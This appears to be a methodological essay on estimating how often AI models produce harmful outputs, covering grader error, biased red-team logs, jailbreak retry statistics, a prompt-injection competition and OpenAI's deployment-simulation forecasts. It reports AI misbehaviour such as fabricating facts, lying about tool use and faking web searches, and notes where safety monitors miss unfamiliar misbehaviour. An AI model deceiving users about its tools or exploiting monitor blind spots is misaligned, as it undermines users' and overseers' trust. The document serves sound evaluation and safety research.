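Sometimes a developer needs to show only that the rate of harmful outputs is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then sets the passing mark lower to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the limit is 20 harmful turns per 100,000 and the grader is the one from the worked example. A model exactly at the limit would draw 118 flags per 100,000 turns. If the developer had measured the grader's false-positive rate on 10,000 harmless turns, the passing mark at the usual 5% level would be about 66 flags per 100,000 turns. A model that never produced anything harmful would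 still draw 100 false flags and fail.

Reusing one model's error rates for another can be worse than making no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the error this caused.

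Fiedler recommends checking Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, before trusting any corrected figure. Although a low J is a good warning, a high J doesn't show that the figure is reliable when harm is rare. The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.90. A second grader, with 80% sensitivity and a 0.01% false-positive rate, has a lower J of 0.80, but a team would need only an eighth as many confirmed harmless turns to calibrate it to the same precision.

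### Blatant cases and subtle ones

Rogan and Gladen's formula uses a fixed sensitivity for the grader, but sensitivity depends on which cases are graded. Red-team logs tend to contain blatant cases because testers push until the result is unmistakable. Harm in ordinary use may be milder or more ambiguous, and graders miss such cases more often.

OpenAI published figures of this kind for a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. On 21 internal transcripts that staff had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of runs. On 63 transcripts labelled as borderline severity 3, it did so in 69%. Some of that drop reflects doubt about the right label. The monitor also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severity-3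 examples at 3 or above.

Suppose a log contains only clear cases, but three in four harmful outputs on the product are borderline. The monitor's real sensitivity would then be about 76%, and an analyst who used the 97.6% sensitivity for clear cases would underestimate the base rate by 22%. If most of the harm were of a kind that the instructions don't mention, the estimate could be less than half the true rate. The 97.6% is also uncertain, because even a monitor that caught all 21 clear transcripts could have a true sensitivity as low as 84%.

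The grader's measured sensitivity also depends on how the harmful cases got into the log. If a team found them by running the grader over its traffic, the log contains only harm that the grader can catch, so its measured sensitivity will be 100%, however much harm it missed.

Some harm is hard to see because it is spread over several turns. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The language-model grader was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that only appear when a reader compares turns, such as a basket that doesn't match the order. The final-reply graders that Williams and colleagues used could have a similar weakness.

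In one batch of 100 test conversations from the same study, the agent's automated quality check flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags, Rogan and Gladen's formula can't return a positive rate, whatever the true rate is. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. But the developers had built the quality check to respond only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes never counted as flags. An analyst should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline that produces the published count.

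The false-positive rate varies similarly with the controls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector tuned to catch 80% of attacks flagged 11.8% of benign runs, 21.8% of failed attacks and 38.7% of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The harmless entries in a red-team log are mostly failed attacks. If attackers hijacked 2% of an agent's runs and the rest were benign, the detector would flag about 13% of all runs. An analyst who corrected that figure using the false-positive rate from failed attacks would get a corrected hijacking rate of −15%.

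### Checks before trusting a corrected rate

The quickest check is to compare the false-positive rate with the flag rate. Dobi and colleagues leave the flag rate uncorrected while false positives are negligible, and start correcting it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flag rate. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the flag rate, so the corrected rate depends on the difference between two large, uncertain numbers.

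Reading a random sample of flags takes little effort and can expose a bad correction. The analyst who assumed a false-positive rate of 0.05% estimated 66 harmful turns per 100,000, which implies that 54% of the flags are real. About 27 of 50 sampled flags should then be harmful, but a reader would find about four.

The reader's count can also replace the false-positive rate in the calculation:

π = flag rate × share of flags that are real / sensitivity

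In the worked example, reading about 1,100 flags would give a relative standard error of 10%, not counting any error in the sensitivity. The subtraction method would need those 12 million confirmed harmless turns to match that precision. A team that can read its own flags has little reason to subtract an assumed false-positive rate.

The people reading the flags also make mistakes. On one of Pinterest's test sets, a single trained reviewer's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three language-model labels, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If a reviewer wrongly confirmed 2.7% of the 100 false flags in the worked example, the number of flags counted as real would rise from 9 to nearly 12. In the same test, taking the majority vote of three human reviewers lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage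 points, so it is worth having several people read each flag.

The validation examples should come from the target population. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample, because a grader may make more mistakes on widely viewed content than on the rest. A team should report sensitivity separately for clear and borderline cases and calculate a base rate from each. With 9 real flags per 100,000 turns, OpenAI's two sensitivity figures would give base rates of 9 and 13 per 100,000. Neither sensitivity figure covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought to include, which only a random sample of unflagged turns can reveal.

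The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly redrawing both the test items and the human-labelled examples at random and recalculating the corrected rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws whole scientific papers because judgments about the same paper are related. A chat product would redraw whole conversations for the same reason. The grader in the AI reviewers study wrongly flagged 3 of 94 negative examples, a false-positive rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. A calibration set of that size may be large enough for a common property, but it would be useless for harm with a base rate of 0.1%.

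An analyst comparing two models should measure the grader's error rates on each. Even if the error rates are equal, false positives make the models look more alike than they are. With the grader from the worked example, true rates of 10 and 20 per 100,000 produce flag rates of 109 and 118 per 100,000, so a model that produces harmful outputs twice as often is flagged only 8% more often.

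## When the prompts were not drawn at random

The corrections described so far assume that cases and controls are random samples of the product's harmful and harmless turns. Logs written by attackers violate this assumption. What an analyst can still learn from such a log depends on why some turns entered it and others didn't.

### Four kinds of selection

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) call a quantity *recoverable* if it must have the same value in any two populations that fit the analyst's assumptions and produce the same selected data. They prove that the risk of harm for a given kind of prompt is recoverable from the log alone if and only if, among prompts of that kind, harmful and harmless turns are equally likely to enter the log.

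Selection by outcome fails this test. This is the invented log's design, which leaves the risks unknown but preserves the odds ratio.

Selection by prompt has the opposite effect. Suppose a team draws 10,000 role-play turns and 10,000 other turns from a month's traffic without looking at the replies, then grades them all. If the base rate is 0.1%, it should find about 60 harmful turns in the role-play group and four or five in the other. Both risks are right for the product, but the overall rate of 0.32% is three times too high because the team chose to make half the sample role-play. To correct it, the team needs only the share of role-play in ordinary use, 10.05%:

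0.1005 × 0.597% + 0.8995 × 0.044% ≈ 0.1%

When selection depends on both the prompt and the outcome, an analyst who knows each turn's probability of selection can weight the turn by the inverse of that probability, as in the two-stage sample. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that practitioners often can't find out these probabilities.

If the probabilities are unknown, even the odds ratio can be wrong. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) studied this kind of bias in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, and *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) applies the theory to studies whose participants are included because of the outcome. It concludes that the odds ratio cannot be recovered when both the outcome and the exposure affect selection. In the invented product, the true odds ratio for role-play is 13.5. The log would show 40.5 if harmful role-play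 turns were three times as likely to enter it as other harmful turns, and 4.5 if they were a third as likely.

| What decides entry to the log | Example | What the log alone identifies | What else the base rate requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Random harmful and random harmless turns | Odds ratios, and feature frequencies among cases and among controls | A known total, the ratio of sampling fractions, or an outside average |
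| Prompt | Equal numbers of role-play and other turns | The risk for each kind of prompt | The share of each kind of prompt in ordinary use |
| Both, with known probabilities | A two-stage sample | The base rate and all of the above | Nothing, if every turn had a chance of selection |
| Both, with unknown probabilities | Most red-team logs | None of the above | New data, such as a random sample of use |

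### Failed attacks as controls

Most red-team logs belong in the last row, partly because their harmless entries are failed attacks. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues contrast red-team datasets with records of what people naturally do.

The instructions to testers also shape the prompts. Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers to avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per attack and describe their plan beforehand. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739 of 38,961, went to a single model because Anthropic wanted to train on the results. Anyone estimating a rate from that log would therefore have to account for the choice of model as well as the choice of prompts.

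Prompts from real users can have the same problem. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from production, but Williams and colleagues describe them as "adversarially selected". The harmless replies in that set therefore don't represent harmless replies in general.

### Retrying until something works

Testers also look at the reply before deciding what to do next. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and that a tester stops at the first success or after 50 attempts. The share of sessions that succeed is

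1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the team saves only the last attempt from each session, 64% of the log will be harmful, 32 times the rate per attempt. If it saves every attempt and divides total successes by total attempts, it gets 2%. If it instead averages the success rates of the sessions, it gets about 7.6%, because a session that succeeds on its first attempt counts as 100%.

Even a complete record gives the right answer only if every goal is equally hard. Suppose attempts succeed 4% of the time on half of the testers' goals and never on the other half. The average chance of success on a first attempt is 2%. But testers will spend 50 attempts on each impossible goal and an average of about 22 on each possible one, so the pooled rate will be 1.2%.

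An analyst who knows only that 64% of sessions succeeded can say little about how often single attempts succeed. If all goals are equally hard, the rate per attempt is 2%. If some goals are always reached on the first attempt and the others never are, the average rate on a first attempt is 64%. Any value in between is also possible.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat without disguising them. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes the model's word choice very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. One published attack method they examined draws 392 replies per request. With that many tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

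A public competition shows how the choice of denominator changes the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 464 participants who hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The log has 271,588 attempts, excluding exact duplicates. Participants saw the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts, and the lower figure counts the roughly 204,000 unjudged attempts as failures.

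*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million). Participants still got each of the 22 models to show every targeted behaviour, so the success rate counted by behaviour was 100%.

The same ambiguity can arise without a human tester. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The model card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can't calculate the rate per response. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count, that rate could range from 0.24% to 1.2%.

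Retrying also gives a grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, 39% of 50-attempt sessions will appear successful against a model that never gives a harmful reply. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier misclassified 45 of 992 harmless replies, or 4.5%. At that rate, 90% of sessions would falsely appear successful. These figures would probably be lower in practice because a grader tends to repeat the same mistakes within a session, but a grader that seems accurate on single replies can still be useless for judging whole sessions.

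Finally, retrying makes the prompts in the log depend on earlier outcomes. If testers try role-play only after direct requests have failed, the log will contain role-play mainly for the hardest goals, and role-play will look less effective than it is. Kaur also warns against treating such attempts as independent. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To get a second trial, the team has to start again with a different operator or random seed.

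Chouldechova and colleagues say that analysts often can't correct these problems afterwards unless the experiment was logged in great detail. They ran new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough. A team that wants to be able to make these corrections later should record every attempt, including abandoned ones, with its order, its session and the rule for stopping.

### What this does to a borrowed average

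The mixture formula from the section on borrowed statistics is very sensitive to bad controls. Suppose the product's true base rate is 0.1% and 60% of its harmful turns use role-play. Suppose also that the log's controls are failed attacks, 10% of which use role-play.

If ordinary users ask for role-play in only 4% of harmless turns, its share of all turns is 4.06%. The formula then gives

(0.0406 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) ≈ −12%.

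If ordinary users ask for role-play in 12% of harmless turns, the estimate is about 4%, as it was when the outside figure came from a different product. Both results use an accurate outside average and a log with the right share of role-play among its cases. The only error is that the controls come from failed attacks instead of ordinary harmless use.

The estimate will be within 10% of the true rate only if the role-play share among the controls is within 0.005 percentage points of the share in ordinary harmless use. There is no reason to expect failed attacks to match ordinary use that closely. Collecting more of them would measure their role-play share more precisely but would not bring it closer to the share in ordinary use.

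### Signs of a mismatch

An impossible estimate is the easiest sign to spot. With 1,000 controls, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points, so an estimate of −12% is more than six standard errors below zero and chance is not a plausible explanation. But this check misses errors that make the estimate too high. An estimate of 4% is possible, and someone who expected a high rate might accept it.

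A second check is to repeat the calculation with other features. In this example, the true base rate is 0.1% throughout:

| Feature | Cases | Controls in the log | Ordinary harmless turns | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play request | 60% | 10% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 90% | 1% | 0.3% | −0.7% |
| Prompt over 200 words | 30% | 20% | 5% | −150% |

If the log and the product matched, all three estimates would agree apart from sampling error. Prompt length gives the most extreme result because it barely separates cases from controls, which magnifies any mismatch. An analyst shouldn't average the three or choose the one that looks most reasonable, because the disagreement means that at least two of them are wrong.

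Agreement among the estimates from different features is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they can all be wrong by the same amount. Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, and 4% of the product's harmless turns come from novelists whose prompts look exactly like the log's successful attacks, while the other harmless turns look like its controls. Every feature will then give an estimate of about 4.1%, which is 41 times too high.

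The analyst can also check how much the logged prompts overlap with those from ordinary use by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier is almost always right, few logged prompts resemble ordinary use, and any estimate will depend heavily on those few. Suppose 1,900 of a log's 2,000 prompts are of kinds that make up 1% of ordinary use, and the other 100 represent the remaining 99%. After weighting the log to match ordinary use, its effective sample size is only about 102.

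### Reweighting by prompt type

If an analyst knows how common each type of prompt is in ordinary use, an obvious remedy is to multiply each type's harm rate in the log by its share of use and add up the results:

π = Σ (share of use) × (risk of harm for that type)

This reweighting fails badly on the invented log, whose cases and controls were chosen by outcome. In that log, 86% of role-play turns and 31% of other turns are harmful. Weighting these rates by 10.05% and 89.95% gives a base rate of 36%, when the true rate is 0.1%. The weights correct the mix of prompt types, but harmful turns are still overrepresented within each type.

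Bareinboim and colleagues prove that reweighting works if, within each type of prompt, entry to the log is unrelated to harm. The log must record each prompt's type, and the analyst must measure each type's share of the population. Every type that occurs in the population must also appear in the log. The recorded features don't have to include everything that influenced selection, as long as prompts that share them were selected independently of harm.

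A red team could satisfy part of this by fixing its prompts in advance and keeping the first reply to each, harmful or not. That removes selection by outcome, but the testers' prompts may still be more dangerous than users' prompts of the same type. Suppose 5% of first replies to the testers' role-play prompts and 2% of first replies to their other prompts are harmful. Reweighting then gives a base rate estimate of 2.3%, which is 23 times the true rate.

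Finer types would help, but perhaps not enough, given how much Angell and colleagues could change a request's risk just by rewording it. They also reduce the overlap between the log and ordinary use. If the analyst divides role-play into a hundred subtypes, the log will have no entries for many of the subtypes that ordinary users request.

Reweighting can still give an upper limit on the base rate if the analyst can defend the weaker assumption that, within each type, users' prompts are on average no more dangerous than the testers'. In the example, the limit would be 2.3%, apart from sampling error. The assumption is plausible for short, direct attacks. It is harder to defend for failures that appear only in long conversations or with uploaded documents if the testers used neither.

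### When part of the use has no match in the log

Some kinds of use may have no counterpart in the log. Let ε be their share of all turns, and let r be the harm rate in the rest, which the analyst has somehow estimated correctly. The log contains no information about harm in the unmatched part, where the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The base rate is therefore between

(1 − ε)r and (1 − ε)r + ε.

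The upper bound on the base rate can't be lower than ε, the share of use that resembles nothing in the log, however many attacks the log contains. If ε is 5% and the rate of harmful outputs in the rest of use is 0.02%, the base rate is between 0.019% and 5.019%. An analyst can't show from the log alone that the base rate is below 0.1% unless the log covers at least 99.9% of use.

A small random sample can greatly narrow this range. If graders check 3,000 random turns from the unmatched 5% and find no harm, the rule of three limits the rate there to about 0.1%. The unmatched part can then add at most 0.005 percentage points, and the upper bound drops from 5.019% to 0.024%. Those 3,000 labels would narrow the range far more than another million attacks of the kinds already in the log.

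When the log comes from real traffic but nobody recorded the sampling fractions, the team can calculate a different bound on the base rate. Suppose half the turns in the log are harmful, and the team is confident that harmful turns were between 1,000 and 100,000 times as likely to enter the log as harmless ones. Dividing the odds of harm in the log by these two ratios gives a base rate between 0.001% and 0.1%. This approach doesn't work for prompts that testers invented, because those turns were never part of the traffic.

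### Why a clean benchmark doesn't bound the deployment rate

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur stresses that this limit applies to the benchmark's own distribution of prompts. Using it to limit the base rate in deployment requires a *linking assumption* that connects the benchmark's prompts to those in deployment.

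In her argument, a model fails on one set of prompts and nowhere else. Those prompts could be extremely rare in the benchmark's distribution but make up almost all of real use. The benchmark would then probably show no failures, even though the deployed model failed nearly every time. Most people would expect a chatbot not to behave like this, but that expectation is a linking assumption that the evaluator has to state and defend.

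Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. She measured similarity in wording and, using a neural network, in meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another, but about 0.06 with the real messages. By two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real use, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents deployment.

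Kaur acknowledges the main limit of this comparison. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly reflects ordinary use, so the benchmarks could differ greatly from it and still resemble the attacks that real adversaries make. She knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could settle the question. Prompts collected for one purpose would also be expected to resemble one another more than they resemble general conversation. The similarity scores show that the benchmark prompts differ from those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they don't measure how much the model's failure rate differs between the two.

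Even if the linking assumption held perfectly, a benchmark of this size would be too small to measure rare harm. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Such a clean result would multiply the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77, while exactly one failure would multiply them by 1.54. A clean result is much stronger evidence against more common failures, because a model with a true rate of 1% would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time.

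These calculations treat the prompts as independent, so they overstate the precision of benchmarks built from templates. If prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family, Kaur's formula divides the sample size by 1.9. The 520 prompts would then provide as much information as about 274 independent ones.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

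A test that produces no harmful outputs can still provide information beyond its yes-or-no results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

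The method extrapolates from the queries with the highest elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a query produces a harmful reply. According to extreme value theory, under certain conditions, the negative logarithm of the cutoff probability for the top 1% of queries, the top 0.1% and so on shrinks by a constant factor each time the group becomes ten times more select. If the cutoff is 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Two more steps take it to about −2.7 and then −1.8, so the most dangerous query in 100,000 should produce a harmful reply about 1.7% of the time.

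Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to transformed probabilities for the ten most dangerous queries. They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Because each line is fit to only ten points, a few unusual queries in the sample can noticeably change the forecast.

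Besides the worst query's risk, which isn't a base rate, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n queries once. If queries are independent and the average risk is π, this chance is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ. A 10% chance over 100,000 queries therefore corresponds to a base rate of about one in a million. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were typically off by a factor of about 20.

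The method assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments they did, because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. An analyst who applied the method to a red-team log would at best forecast what would happen if the same testers kept attacking in the same way.

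*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fits forecasts of a small language model's failures to 44 prompts from the mildest of five families of attack, then tests them on 891 prompts from the other four. This mismatch increased the forecast error for the original model in nine of ten runs. Training the model to fail more predictably reduced the error in all ten. However, the training used samples of the kinds of prompt expected in deployment, so the experiment doesn't cover attacks that nobody anticipated.

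### What attacks do establish

A red-team log is much better evidence about whether a failure is possible than about how often it happens. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof", and their objections to attack success rates don't apply to it. If a tester gets a model to give dangerous instructions and a colleague can reproduce the result, the model is capable of giving them, however strange the prompt was.

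Kaur calculates that if a procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a failure when the model is incapable of it, a reproduced failure multiplies by 20 the odds that the model is capable of it. A clean benchmark result leaves those odds almost unchanged if the failure is rare.

Failed attacks can also be informative if the team knows how often its method works on other models. Suppose a full campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptably safe models, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. The team therefore needs both success rates to interpret a failure. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, and she says that developers almost never report the success rate on a model known to be unsafe.

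A failure can be possible without mattering in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search optimised to find failures can turn up some that are too rare to occur in deployment, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. The attackers in the prompt-injection competition had unusual advantages, since they could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore present their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to one-step attacks, not as the frequency of real attacks.

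A team with access to traffic can estimate how much a known attack contributes to the base rate by searching the traffic for it. Suppose an attack template appears in two of every million turns, and 30% of the replies to those turns are harmful. The template then contributes 0.6 harmful turns per million. The sum of these contributions over all known attacks, counting each turn only once, is a lower bound on π because it leaves out failures the testers didn't find.

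## A test against production rates

Analysts who estimate a base rate from an enriched log can rarely check their estimate. OpenAI can, because it runs both an enriched evaluation and the product whose rates that evaluation might predict. Williams and colleagues published both sets of figures together, along with several attempts to estimate the production rates from the evaluation results.

### Four deployments, one set of graders

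Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive ChatGPT models. These were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before replying. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful replies, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine mostly involve dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

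GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation, with separate instructions for each category. The same graders labelled the forecasts and the real conversations, so a grader's mistakes affect both. This makes the comparison more trustworthy than either rate alone.

GPT-5.4 is the strictest test because the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, which came from a two-week window starting a week after release. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

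### No single conversion factor

Challenging Prompts, the set drawn from earlier models' failures, covers nine of the 20 categories. The table shows GPT-5.4's failure rate on these prompts, its failure rate in ordinary use, and, in the last column, the first rate divided by the second.

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Production rate per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
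| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

If an analyst had learned the ratio for violence and applied it to sexual content, the estimate would have been 5.4 per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the real rate. Applying the ratio for sexual content to violence would have given an estimate 20 times too high. The categories also rank differently in the evaluation than in production. Violence had the second-highest failure rate on Challenging Prompts but only the fifth-highest rate in production, where sexual content had the highest. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, no multiplier could have worked,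 because GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt in those categories but still produced harmful outputs in ordinary use.

The ratio also changes from model to model within a category. For violence it stayed between about 800 and 1,280 across the four models, which is steady enough to be useful. For hate it ranged from about 120 to 1,030. An analyst who had seen only one earlier model would not have known whether a category's ratio was steady or variable.

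### An anchor from earlier models

Williams and colleagues tried to repair the conversion with outside information. OpenAI already had production rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as well as their scores on Challenging Prompts. For each category separately, the team fitted a straight line to those three models,

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β,

and then used GPT-5.4's score to read off a predicted production rate. The constant β plays much the same part as the intercept correction did for the invented log, since it absorbs the unknown degree of enrichment. If α is 1, the line amounts to a fixed conversion factor for that category. If α is between 0 and 1, the production rate changes by a smaller proportion than the score.

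The next table compares these predictions with two others. The first is that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The second comes from deployment simulation, described below. All figures are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Fitted line | GPT-5.2's rate | Deployment simulation | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
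| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

For harassment, violence and self-harm, the fitted line's predictions differed from the observed rates by about a third or less, while the raw failure rates were hundreds of times too high. But for non-violent wrongdoing, the line's prediction was 16 times too low.

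That error comes from GPT-5.4's perfect score. The three earlier models had failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of these prompts. Zero has no logarithm, so the procedure adds half a failure to the count, which appears to have turned GPT-5.4's score into a failure rate of roughly 0.15%. The line then had to be extended to a failure rate about fifty times lower than any it had been fitted to. The prediction also depends on the number of prompts. If OpenAI had used twice as many and GPT-5.4 had still passed them all, the prediction would have dropped from 0.7 to about 0.4 per 100,000. For extremism, the earlier models had perfect scores too, so the scores showed no trend to fit, and the prediction was more than thirty times too low.

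Even where the scores were not zero, some of the lines make little sense. Refitting them from the published figures gives a slope of 0.43 for harassment, but −0.60 for violent wrongdoing and −0.96 for sexual content. A negative slope means that a worse score on Challenging Prompts predicts a lower rate in production. GPT-5.2 failed on fewer of the sexual-content prompts than GPT-5.1 (3.9% against 6.6%) but produced more disallowed sexual content in use (88.7 per 100,000 turns against 53.0). GPT-5.4 then did worse on the prompts, so the line predicted a fall in production, but the real rate rose. The team had only three points to estimate each line's two parameters, so it had almost no way to tell a real relationship from chance.

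The method assumes that the relationship between the test and ordinary use will be the same for the next model. For that to hold, the prompts and graders have to stay the same, users have to keep asking for the same kinds of things, and any change in the model has to affect its behavior on the hardest prompts and on ordinary ones similarly. The last condition is the most doubtful, because developers train new models to avoid known failures. A new model can improve greatly on those while failing as often as before elsewhere.

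In this case, OpenAI would have made better predictions by using the earlier production rates and ignoring the enriched evaluation. GPT-5.2's production rate was closer to the actual rate than the fitted line was in five of the nine categories. Its typical error (the geometric mean) was a factor of 1.6, compared with about 3 for the line.

### Regenerating replies to ordinary prompts

Deployment simulation avoids the conversion problem by starting from prompts that nobody selected for difficulty. The team draws user turns at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that point. The new model then writes the next reply, and graders label it. The share of replies they mark as misbehaviour is the forecast. This is a random sample of prompts from the target population, except that the prompts predate the new model's release.

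Simulation beat the fitted line in six of the nine categories. It was also better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three model changes, 13 of the 27 production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

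Across all categories and models, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that identifies the common ones will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors about ten times larger.

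The team had expected simulation to beat the previous model's rates overall, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), even though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count, so the average depends mostly on common behaviours and hardly at all on rare ones such as extremism. Simulation did much worse on fabricated facts, where it predicted 127 per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 322. It did much better on lying about tools, where it predicted 198, GPT-5.2's rate was 65, and the observed rate was 207.

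Simulation was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A developer who relies on the previous rate alone, however, gets no warning when a new model is worse. Nobody knows before a release how much the rates will change, so a developer has good reason to calculate both figures and investigate when they differ.

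### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the observed rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own production conversations. Since this rules out changes in what users ask, any gap between this simulation's rates and the real ones must come from differences between the simulated and real environments. The gap between the two simulations shows the effect of using prompts from an older model's conversations. For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. Without that error, the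 largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

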